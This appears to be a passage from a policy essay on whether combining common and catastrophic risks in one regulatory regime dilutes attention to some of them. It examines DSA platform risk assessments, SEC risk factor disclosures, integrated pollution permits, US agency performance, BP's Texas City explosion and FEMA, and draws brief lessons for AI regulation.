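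Regulators can prevent this if they have their own evidence about results and can penalise a poor assessment as well as a missing one. It also helps if someone inside the company is accountable for the outcome. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using records from 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Making particular staff or a committee responsible did the most to bring women and Black men into management, while diversity training and rating managers on diversity did the least. The offices that Edelman considered symbolic can evidently become effective, much as Biber thought that biologists hired under US environmental law could shift their agencies' priorities.

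### Four headings for every large platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a good place to look for this process. Articles 34 and 35 make the largest platforms and search engines assess their systemic risks every year and reduce them. The Act names four groups of risk:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
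- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* notes that the Act has no single definition of systemic risk and relies instead on this non-exhaustive list. So in principle, a platform should also look for risks that aren't on the list.

Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, read the first two rounds of reports from social media companies and found that they mostly kept to the four listed groups of risks. The main exception was Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, suggests that an example published by the European Commission may have prompted even that addition. Listing a risk clearly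 matters if companies rarely look beyond the list. Unlisted risks could also be missed under open duties like the one in the EU's AI code, which leaves companies to decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

The companies do distinguish grave risks from milder ones. Watolla reports how Facebook rated three kinds of illegal content, on a scale where tier 5 is the worst:

| Illegal content on Facebook | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
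|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 2 | 2 |

If these ratings are right, Facebook took child abuse more seriously than copyright even though both were on the same list. But all three risks end up in tier 2, and outsiders can't tell whether Facebook's safeguards are really that much better against child abuse or whether its ratings simply tend to end up there. Comparing companies doesn't help much, because Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no such scale.

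The clearest difference in depth between types of risk is in the coverage of fundamental rights. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), examined three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that most of the first reports had no separate section on fundamental rights, though they had sections for the other types of risk. By the later rounds, every platform except YouTube had one. The reports had become easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. Each ran to more than 100 pages, but none covered the full range of rights in the EU's charter.

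TikTok, for example, gave its remaining risk to fundamental rights a single rating of "medium". It named the five rights it considered most relevant without rating each one, so a serious danger to one of them could disappear into the overall rating. (The experiments on long side-effect lists had a similar problem, because people judged all the side effects together.)

None of the five platforms meaningfully assessed how its own systems affect privacy, even though they all collect vast amounts of personal data. Covering many risks at once may have diluted their attention, but the companies may also think they have already dealt with privacy under the GDPR. ECNL says they should at least include the relevant findings in the DSA report. A thin section in a combined report can therefore mean either that a company neglected the risk or that it addressed the risk under another law.

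The reports are also weak on how safeguards affect each other. Automatic filters that remove illegal posts can also remove lawful ones, so protecting users from one listed risk can expose them to another. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok restored content after about 43% of complaints, yet it reported more than 98% accuracy for its automated moderation. Both of TikTok's figures could be right, since people mostly complain about removals that look wrong, but ECNL found that TikTok's risk assessment did not meaningfully discuss the gap between them.

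X's figures are harder to defend. Users appealed about 2% of the labels that X put on posts to restrict their reach, and X reversed 1% of the labels they appealed. X took this to mean that its labels were about 99% accurate. But for every 10,000 labels, there were only about 200 appeals and two reversals, and these figures don't show how many of the other 9,800 labels were right.

*From Reports to Reality* (2025) found no formal link between the risks in Instagram's assessment, such as election disinformation, and the results in its separate moderation reports. Readers therefore can't use those reports to check the assessment.

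### Elections and violence against women

The reports always had a section on elections, but it wasn't always thorough. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European democracy groups Liberties and EPD, rated the second published round of reports on four benchmarks from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). Meta, Google and LinkedIn each scored between 1 and 3 on all four. Meta's 1 was for how far outsiders could check whether its safeguards worked. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors" such as foreign governments, and said little about how their own systems choose which political posts people see. Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress since the first round.

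In the earlier round, Liberties and EPD noticed that the Facebook and Instagram assessments were nearly identical, even though the two services have different users and content. A template would produce this similarity, but a company that runs two services with the same rules also has some reason to repeat itself.

TikTok's first published report shows that a company can complete a section on a risk and still miss the danger. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the report's eight pages on elections and civic discourse don't mention coordinated fake behaviour or manipulation of TikTok's recommender system. The report came out in November 2024, the month of the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian authorities then reported massive disinformation campaigns and bots on TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor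 din România* (2026). The Commission is still investigating whether TikTok met its obligations.

Violence against women seems to fare no better. Frauen gegen Gewalt's *Policy Paper on the Digital Services Act and digital gender-based violence* (2026) examined assessments from services including Instagram, Snapchat and Pornhub, and concluded that they systematically played down this violence.

Each reviewer looked mainly at the type of risk they campaign on, and each found the treatment of it thin. If every section is thin, the reports aren't evidence of dilution, because they can't show that one risk took effort away from another. Companies might have written equally vague reports under four separate laws. The missing sections on fundamental rights are better evidence that a broad, hard-to-measure item loses out. Companies later added those sections, mostly without the analysis, which looks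 like symbolic compliance.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, could have set a higher standard with its first overview of the risks, published in 2025. Watolla found that the chapter on risks followed the Act's four groups in order, without examining which risks were most prominent. The Board listed safeguards without judging whether they worked, and it declined to identify best practices, although the Act calls for them.

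### Which weak assessments the Commission has challenged

The Commission has been less forgiving. These are its main actions on the listed risks up to early December 2026:

| Risk | Action |
|---|---|
| Illegal products | Temu fined €200 million in May 2026 |
| Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026 |
| Minors | Preliminary findings in 2026 against Meta, TikTok and four pornography sites |
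| Mental health | Preliminary findings against TikTok in February and November 2026 |
| Elections | TikTok investigation open since December 2024 |
| Gender-based violence | Investigation of X's Grok chatbot open since January 2026 |

The European Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, because its risk assessment was poor. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Officials could compare these results with Temu's description of the risk, which is how a regulator stops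 an assessment from becoming a checklist.

The Meta case bears on both sides of the argument. The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements in its first four annual assessments, and that the risk remained largely unchanged. Listing the risk apparently didn't lead Meta to fix the problem, but it did give the Commission a way to challenge Meta for failing to do so. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

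Selling dangerous toys and running scams were illegal long before the DSA, although the Act makes it easier to hold the platform responsible. Older law did not prohibit recommending one sad video after another. In November, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's feed breached the Act by making such recommendations, because endless content about sadness, isolation or body image can harm vulnerable adults and minors. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* covers both the company's risk assessment and its safeguards. If the finding is confirmed, it would be a strong example of a combined list giving a regulator grounds for enforcement that older law lacked.

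The weaker sections have had less attention. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes children's safety as a clear priority for the Commission. For example, the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". It has sometimes addressed a fundamental right when protecting children. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* that the Commission's July finding against TikTok concerned children's privacy, because users aged 13 to 15 could easily make their accounts public. Adults' privacy and free expression have played a much smaller part in these cases.

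Costache (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, reported in October that the election case was still open, nearly two years after the vote. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge (2026), in *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, think the Act is particularly well suited to addressing violence against women but has also yet to produce results there in practice.

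This pattern fits Biber's prediction that an agency will favour the goals it can measure. Officials can buy a hundred chargers and test them, but they can't observe how Romania's election would have gone without TikTok. Politics could also explain the pattern, since protecting children is popular and few people defend scams, while any ruling on election content will anger someone.

Of the rules considered here, the DSA is probably the closest to the EU's AI code. The Commission enforces both against large technology companies, and both rely on the companies' own risk assessments. The DSA offers some support for the dilution claim, mainly from the treatment of fundamental rights, and better support for the claim that a list helps regulators act on present harms. It is much less informative about catastrophic risks, because the cases so far concern harms that happen often enough to sample.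 A regulator could send matched job applications through an AI hiring system, much like the mystery shopping in the Temu case, but there is no similar test for loss of control.

### Thirty risk factors and a two-page summary

Since 2005, American companies have had to list their risk factors in their annual reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, originally asked for the "most significant" ones, but companies include many more. A typical section puts cyberattacks, recessions, lawsuits, new competitors and natural disasters in one long list.

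Risk factor sections have helped make annual reports much longer. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used a computer model to sort the text into 150 topics, and three of these, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all the growth. Over the same period, the reports as a whole became more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate (standard wording that would fit almost any company).

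A study of 50 large companies in ten industries found that their risk factor disclosures were typically vague and repetitive, according to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*.

Companies have good reason to write this way, since shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, but nobody sues over an extra one. US law also gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, provided the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. In the multitask model's terms, this rewards companies for covering everything and gives them very little for helping readers find the main danger.

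Even so, the lists contain useful information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues, in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), found that riskier companies listed more risk factors and gave more space to the types of risk they actually faced. This suggests that companies were still distinguishing important risks from trivial ones.

How specific the text is also matters. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used a computer to count names, places, dates, amounts of money and similar details relative to the length of the text. Stock market reactions were stronger when companies' risk disclosures were more specific, and specific disclosures helped analysts judge how risky a company was. A long list of specific risks could therefore be more useful than a short list of vague ones, although companies that write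 specific disclosures may also differ in other ways from those that write vague ones.

In 2020 the SEC tried to make risk factor sections easier to use. According to the National Law Review, the SEC was concerned about their growing length and about generic risks that could apply to any company. Companies must now use headings, put generic risks at the end, and, if the section exceeds 15 pages, add a summary of no more than two pages at the front of the document. The SEC also changed the test from the "most significant" risks to "material" ones, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

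The page limit had some effect at first. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021) covers a review of 439 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Only 19% of them, or about 83, went over 15 pages and so needed a summary. Another 32 had cut a longer section to 15 pages or fewer, and only one of those wrote a summary anyway. If all 32 would otherwise have stayed over the limit, then about 28% of the companies facing the requirement avoided it by shortening their text:

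32 / (83 + 32) ≈ 0.28

The SEC had predicted that some companies would do this. Its estimate that 40% of all companies would need a summary was far too high for this group.

The shortening didn't last across the group. *"Risk Factor" Sections Keep Getting Lengthier, But Don't Blame the Lawyers!* (2023) reports that the numbers of pages and risk factors were still rising two years after the change. In 2023 they seemed to level off, at an average of 13.5 pages and 31.5 risk factors, and about a quarter of the companies needed a summary. The rule may have kept the sections from growing even longer, but there are no similar companies without the rule to compare them with.

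Risk factors have occasionally given regulators grounds to act against a company. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case over its risk disclosures. It had told investors that its users' data might be misused, when it already knew that a developer had sold data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The SEC could act only because Facebook had misled investors, and the penalty was much smaller than the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay that same month to the Federal Trade Commission, the agency responsible for privacy.

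The risk factors that companies disclose are a poor model for most AI risk lists. They concern dangers to shareholders, and these rules do not require a company to reduce the dangers it describes. They support the part of the dilution claim about vague, padded documents, but they do not show that anyone put less work into managing the most serious risk. They are more relevant to the public reports that AI companies write about themselves. If those companies face lawsuits for leaving out a risk but no penalty for being vague, their reports will probably get longer in the same way.

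### One permit for air, water and waste

Environmental regulators combined their rules because reducing one kind of pollution can increase another. A factory can wash the sulphur dioxide out of its smoke, but this leaves it with dirty water or sludge. If different officials regulate air and water pollution, each can approve a change that makes the other's problem worse.

Separate rules can also direct money to the wrong place. Around 1990, the oil company Amoco and the US Environmental Protection Agency jointly studied a refinery in Yorktown, Virginia. Federal rules were making Amoco spend about $31 million to control benzene from the refinery's waste water. Far more benzene was escaping at the loading dock, which those rules didn't cover. Controls there would have cost a fraction as much.

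In 1996 the EU adopted a directive that required permits for large industrial sites to cover air, water and waste together. Styles, O'Brien and Jones made one of the few attempts to measure the results of such permits in *A Quantitative Integrated Assessment of Pollution Prevention* (2009). They combined the emissions of 27 Irish pharmaceutical plants into a single index, weighted by environmental damage. The total fell by 40% between 2001 and 2007. Because production had changed, they also estimated how much the plants would have polluted without any improvement, and found that actual pollution was 45% below that level. They attributed 20 percentage points of the difference to regulation and 25 to changes the companies would have made anyway.

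The fall in pollution was measured, but the estimate of how much each cause contributed relies on questionnaires from 20 industry representatives, who may not know what their companies would have done under other rules. The study also had no comparison group of plants with separate permits. It suggests that regulators can run a combined regime and get results, but it can't show that combining the permits caused those results.

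These permits resemble AI regulation more closely than the other two regimes do in one respect, because a factory's air and water pollution come from the same process, just as a model's biases and its knowledge of weapons come from the same training. An AI regulator that looks at both could notice if a filter against weapons advice also blocked harmless questions more often when they came from speakers of some languages, which two separate regulators might each miss.

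Combined pollution permits provide little evidence about whether combined lists dilute attention or legitimize neglected risks, because air, water and waste each had their own laws and inspectors before the permits were combined. Inspectors can also measure pollution directly in a chimney or a river, and a combined permit can still set a separate limit for each pollutant.

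## Agencies and companies responsible for both frequent and catastrophic harms

Some organisations have to prevent both frequent and catastrophic harms. A refinery has to avoid sprained ankles as well as explosions, and an emergency agency prepares for storms and terrorist attacks. An inspector can measure a frequent harm such as chimney smoke, but nobody can measure an explosion that hasn't happened. These organisations' records go back decades, much further than those of any AI framework.

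### Scores for 144 federal agencies

After the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the 2011 nuclear meltdown at Fukushima, politicians blamed regulators that also had other jobs. Japan's nuclear safety agency, for example, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) examines whether American regulators with other jobs generally do worse.

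The White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. For each agency, Carrigan averaged the part of the grades that showed how far programmes had met their goals, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

| Programmes the agency runs | Agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory | 11 | 63.3 |
| Only non-regulatory | 95 | 56.2 |
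| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of programme scored about 9 points lower than the rest. After Carrigan adjusted for their budgets and political leanings, the gap was 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true gap could be quite small.

The graders worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with a conservative reputation got better grades. A difference in reputation like the one between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was measuring. But he found the same 9.5-point gap when he compared agencies within the same department, so politics probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

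On average, these agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and their other programmes (48.2). If one job simply took effort from the other, we might expect them to do well at one and badly at the other. The averages don't rule out neglect, though, because both would fall if half the agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected everything else.

Carrigan also tested whether staff confusion explained the gap in scores between the combined agencies and others. In government surveys, 29% of employees at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Adjusting for this difference removed only 14% of the gap.

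The study's more basic limit as evidence about risk lists is that it doesn't show that regulating more risks makes an agency worse. Carrigan counted an agency as combined if it regulated and also did something else, such as handing out grants or running a service. An agency that regulated ten unrelated risks and did nothing else would belong to the group with the highest scores.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people. Staff at the Social Security Administration, for example, were used to helping people claim pensions. In the 1970s they also had to evaluate disability claims, which brought them into conflict with people who had once supported them. The old immigration service likewise had to keep illegal immigrants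 out while helping foreign farm workers enter.

A ministry that tries to attract AI companies while also policing them has conflicting goals, however short its list of risks. Putting biased AI and AI-enabled weapons on one list doesn't create this conflict, because rules against either one restrain the developer.

Carrigan warns that the usual remedies can also do damage. An agency that ranks its goals may neglect the ones at the bottom, and one that separates them internally may fail to coordinate related work. The agency that regulated offshore oil had both problems at various times.

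### The offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed the government, and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded, causing a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide MMS's work among three agencies because its missions conflicted.

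The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports on a seminar about whether the spill would have been less likely if the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had only regulated drilling and not also collected revenue. Carrigan thinks revenue collection had much less to do with the spill than most people believed. He starts with the arrangement that MMS replaced in 1982.

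Before then, the US Geological Survey collected royalties and supervised existing leases, while the Bureau of Land Management planned and sold new ones. The Geological Survey was a scientific body and did the accounts badly, which a government commission said was costing several hundred million dollars a year. Splitting the management of offshore leases between the two agencies also led to disputes and backlogs.

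MMS's structure was meant to solve both problems. One division handled offshore leasing and safety, and another collected the money. In 2008, 56% of MMS's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators worked. With the two groups so far apart, the accounting work seems unlikely to have distracted the inspectors.

The two divisions could still compete for money. Congress criticised the revenue division far more often, and Carrigan found that Congress gave that division more funding at the expense of the offshore one. Strictly separating teams can't prevent this form of dilution, because it happens when someone else sets their budgets.

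Separating the offshore staff from the people who checked royalties also caused problems. When an oil company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff didn't pass the correction on, so it could take years for anyone to notice a wrong payment.

Leasing and safety were not separated in this way, and the conflict between them was more serious. Some of the agency's scientists said that managers routinely overruled them when they found environmental risks. Carrigan attributes the emphasis on drilling mainly to politics, since from the mid-1990s presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more American oil. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that MMS was doing exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, but it would not also have been responsible for selling leases.

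Carrigan concludes that combining roles can be better than dividing them, even though combined agencies tend to score worse. The failures before 1982 are good evidence that division has drawbacks, but they were mostly failures to collect money and process applications, so they don't show how a separate safety regulator would have dealt with the Deepwater Horizon. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of Carrigan's later book describes a costly cycle in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, split them to prevent neglect, and sometimes recombine them when coordination suffers.

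Oil spills from offshore drilling in American waters were at historic lows until 2010. Carrigan points out that this didn't prove the industry was safe, because a good record on common accidents can hide the risk of a rare one. BP had already made the mistake of treating such a record as proof of safety at one of its refineries.

### An injury rate mistaken for an explosion risk

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. One of its towers normally held about six and a half feet of liquid. That day the level reached 158 feet, while a badly calibrated instrument showed it below nine feet and falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum open to the air and shot out of the drum's top, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour.

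The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near work trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007). The board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reported that another 180 people were injured in its full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

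The blog post *US Agency Says Cost Cutting, Ignored Warnings Caused BP Explosion* (2006) points out that before the explosion, BP's refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average. That rate mostly measured personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes that usually hurt one person. Engineers distinguish this from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions.

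At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former Secretary of State, to review all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The findings of the panel and the board suggest how this happened:

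1. Injuries were common enough to count. Managers could compare one period with the next and see whether their efforts were working.
2. BP used the same word for both problems. Its goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" covered a twisted ankle and an explosion alike.
3. Managers worked on what the number measured. Between 2002 and 2005 their improvements were largely aimed at slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents.
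4. The injury rate improved, and executives took this as good news about safety in general.
5. Staff combined the data as they passed it up the company. By the time it formally reached the head of the refining business, it no longer included separate figures for each refinery.

The lack of explosions could not correct the mistake. Suppose a refinery's risk of a major explosion doubles, from once in 50 years to once in 25. The chance of three years in a row without one barely changes:

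(1 − 1/50)³ ≈ 0.94 and (1 − 1/25)³ ≈ 0.88

Three years without a catastrophic accident are almost as likely at the more dangerous refinery as at the safer one. But if injuries doubled from 50 a year to 100, the increase would be obvious within months.

BP had better evidence. In 2002 a new manager found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline", and a follow-up study raised serious concerns about a major accident. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed a death at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. The Baker panel concluded that BP either didn't understand or didn't accept what its data on process safety meant.

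The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the government's workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. An investigator said this had reduced its attention to rare catastrophes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight* notes that OSHA had made only one process safety inspection at Texas City, despite several fatal accidents there over 30 years. After the explosion, OSHA fined BP more than $21 million (Department of Energy, 2007).

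### Whether the injury work displaced anything

Texas City is a clear case of people misreading a number. It is harder to show that work on slips and falls took staff or money away from preventing explosions, because BP was cutting both anyway. It ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs in 1999 and asked for another 25% in 2004. The first cut reduced the number of control room operators for that part of the refinery from two to one, and in 2003 BP gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. On the day of the explosion, some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Cost was also one reason the refinery kept the open drum and didn't install a flare, which would have burned off the vapour.

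The two investigations differ somewhat on cost cutting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed it directly. The Baker panel, which wasn't asked to find the cause of the explosion, didn't find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

Investigators found two signs of competition between tasks. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose in 2004, but most of the increase went on meeting environmental rules and responding to accidents and breakdowns, and preventive maintenance still got too little attention. The Baker panel also described "initiative overload" at the refineries, where headquarters had sent down so many well-meant programmes that staff couldn't keep up, and thought this might have harmed process safety. That is close to what the dilution claim predicts, though the panel didn't measure how many hours the programmes took.

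We should be careful about drawing lessons from a refinery that people studied because it exploded. Other oil companies relied on injury rates in the same way, and most of their refineries didn't blow up. The Baker panel's review is more useful here than most accident reports because it also covered four refineries that hadn't had this disaster. It found significant problems with process safety culture at all five, but some were much worse than others. In a survey, 27% of operators at Texas City and 36% at Toledo, Ohio, lacked confidence that process safety issues were thoroughly investigated, compared with only 3% at Cherry Point, in Washington state. All five refineries answered to the same headquarters, so local management and history must have mattered a lot. None had separate organisations for the two kinds of safety, so the review lacks the comparison needed to test the dilution claim.

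### Separate numbers for explosions

Both investigations recommended measuring process safety separately. The Baker panel wanted BP to track both lagging indicators, which count failures such as fires and leaks, and leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, which show that protection is weakening before anything goes wrong. The panel also wanted an independent monitor to report on BP's progress to its board every year for at least five years.

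The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for these indicators in April 2010. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that the standard has four tiers. The first two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and individual sites use the other two internally. BP also made several directors responsible for overseeing process safety and began to track fires, leaks and overdue inspections.

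This was a change for BP, which had put little or no emphasis on process safety before the explosion, according to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Leaks are now counted separately, so a falling injury rate can less easily hide a rise in leaks.

An indicator is unreliable, though, if incidents go unreported. The Baker panel looked at "high potential" incidents, in which the most serious probable outcome was a major accident. There should be many more of these than of actual major accidents. From 2000 to 2005, Texas City reported five high potential incidents and 14 major ones. Whiting, in Indiana, had ten major incidents in the first three of those years but reported no high potential ones. The refineries were clearly missing or not reporting most of their close calls. When close calls are underreported like this, a sudden rise in reports can mean that reporting has improved.

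There is little evidence that the new indicators prevented accidents. By March 2025 the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City, which means that the organisations concerned had responded acceptably, but not that accidents had become rarer. In the one still open, the board asks OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. Organisations have therefore done much more to fix misleading numbers than to address cost cutting.

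BP's later record is mixed at best. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded the month the indicator standard came out, killing 11 people. Executives were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work for a day. The standard was written for refineries and petrochemical plants, but the lesson about injury rates applied to the rig too. In 2022, another vessel overflowed at the Toledo refinery, which the Baker panel had reviewed, and a fire killed two workers.

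Two disasters can't show that the indicators failed, since there might have been more disasters without the indicators. The industry had no effective way to measure process safety before the new standard, so there isn't a good baseline. A better test would follow many refineries from the year each adopted the indicators and check whether large leaks then fell faster than at refineries that adopted them later.

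AI companies could easily make BP's mistake, because they also use "safety" for very different things. If a developer reports that its new model gives 80% fewer offensive answers, that is useful to know, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Reporting a separate result for each risk would prevent this confusion, as well as the confusion caused by averaged scores. The comparison with BP is limited because some present harms from AI, such as biased hiring, are also hard to count.

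### Storms in a department built for terrorism

At Texas City a common harm drew attention away from a rare one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the best-known example of a rare harm drawing attention away from common ones. FEMA coordinates federal help after disasters, most of which are storms and floods. In March 2003 it lost its independence and joined the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the September 2001 terrorist attacks.

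Critics warned that the Department of Homeland Security, which was created to fight terrorism and included FEMA, would neglect natural disasters. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people. FEMA's response was slow and confused. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA during the storm and resigned over the response, later told senators that natural disasters had become the department's stepchild, though he had reason to blame someone else.

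The department's spending is better evidence. A month before Katrina, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the department's grants to police, firefighters and other emergency workers. Almost three-quarters of the money that year went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Of the 15 disaster scenarios the department had written for planning, 12 were terrorist attacks.

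But the same auditors found that more than 80% of the skills and equipment on the department's list for emergency workers would be useful in other disasters as well as attacks. A city that bought radios with a terrorism grant could use them in a flood. Such overlap should limit dilution, so the share of money labelled "terrorism" probably overstates how much storm preparation the country lost.

After 2001, FEMA's new department favoured preparing for terrorism over preparing for storms because the political rewards were much larger. Biber's theory might suggest that agencies favour whatever they can measure, which here would be storms, since they come every year and officials can measure how quickly help arrives. In the multitask model, however, an agency's priorities depend on the rewards. An AI regulator could similarly neglect discrimination if it were set up after an AI-enabled attack,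 or weapons if it were set up after a hiring scandal.

FEMA's earlier history suggests that its move into the department explains less of the failure in 2005. The agency was independent in 1992, when people criticised its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida. It was still independent later in the 1990s, when it had a much better reputation under a director with experience of managing disasters. Independence evidently didn't guarantee good work, and losing it may not have been the main reason for the failure. Katrina was also far larger than the storms FEMA usually dealt with, and state and local governments made serious mistakes.

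The Coast Guard, which joined the Department of Homeland Security on the same day as FEMA, is the closest available comparison. It too had to add counter-terrorism to older work, such as rescuing people at sea. It rescued more than 33,000 people during Katrina, and its response was one of the few that almost everyone praised. The law that created the department required it to keep the Coast Guard intact and protected the Coast Guard's other missions. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA similar protection and returned some of the work it had lost, but left it inside the department.

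That suggests a combined organisation can keep up its older work if the law protects that work. The two agencies aren't closely comparable, though. The Coast Guard had its own helicopters, boats and trained crews near the disaster, while FEMA mostly had to arrange help from others, so the Coast Guard might have done better in 2005 even without the legal protection.
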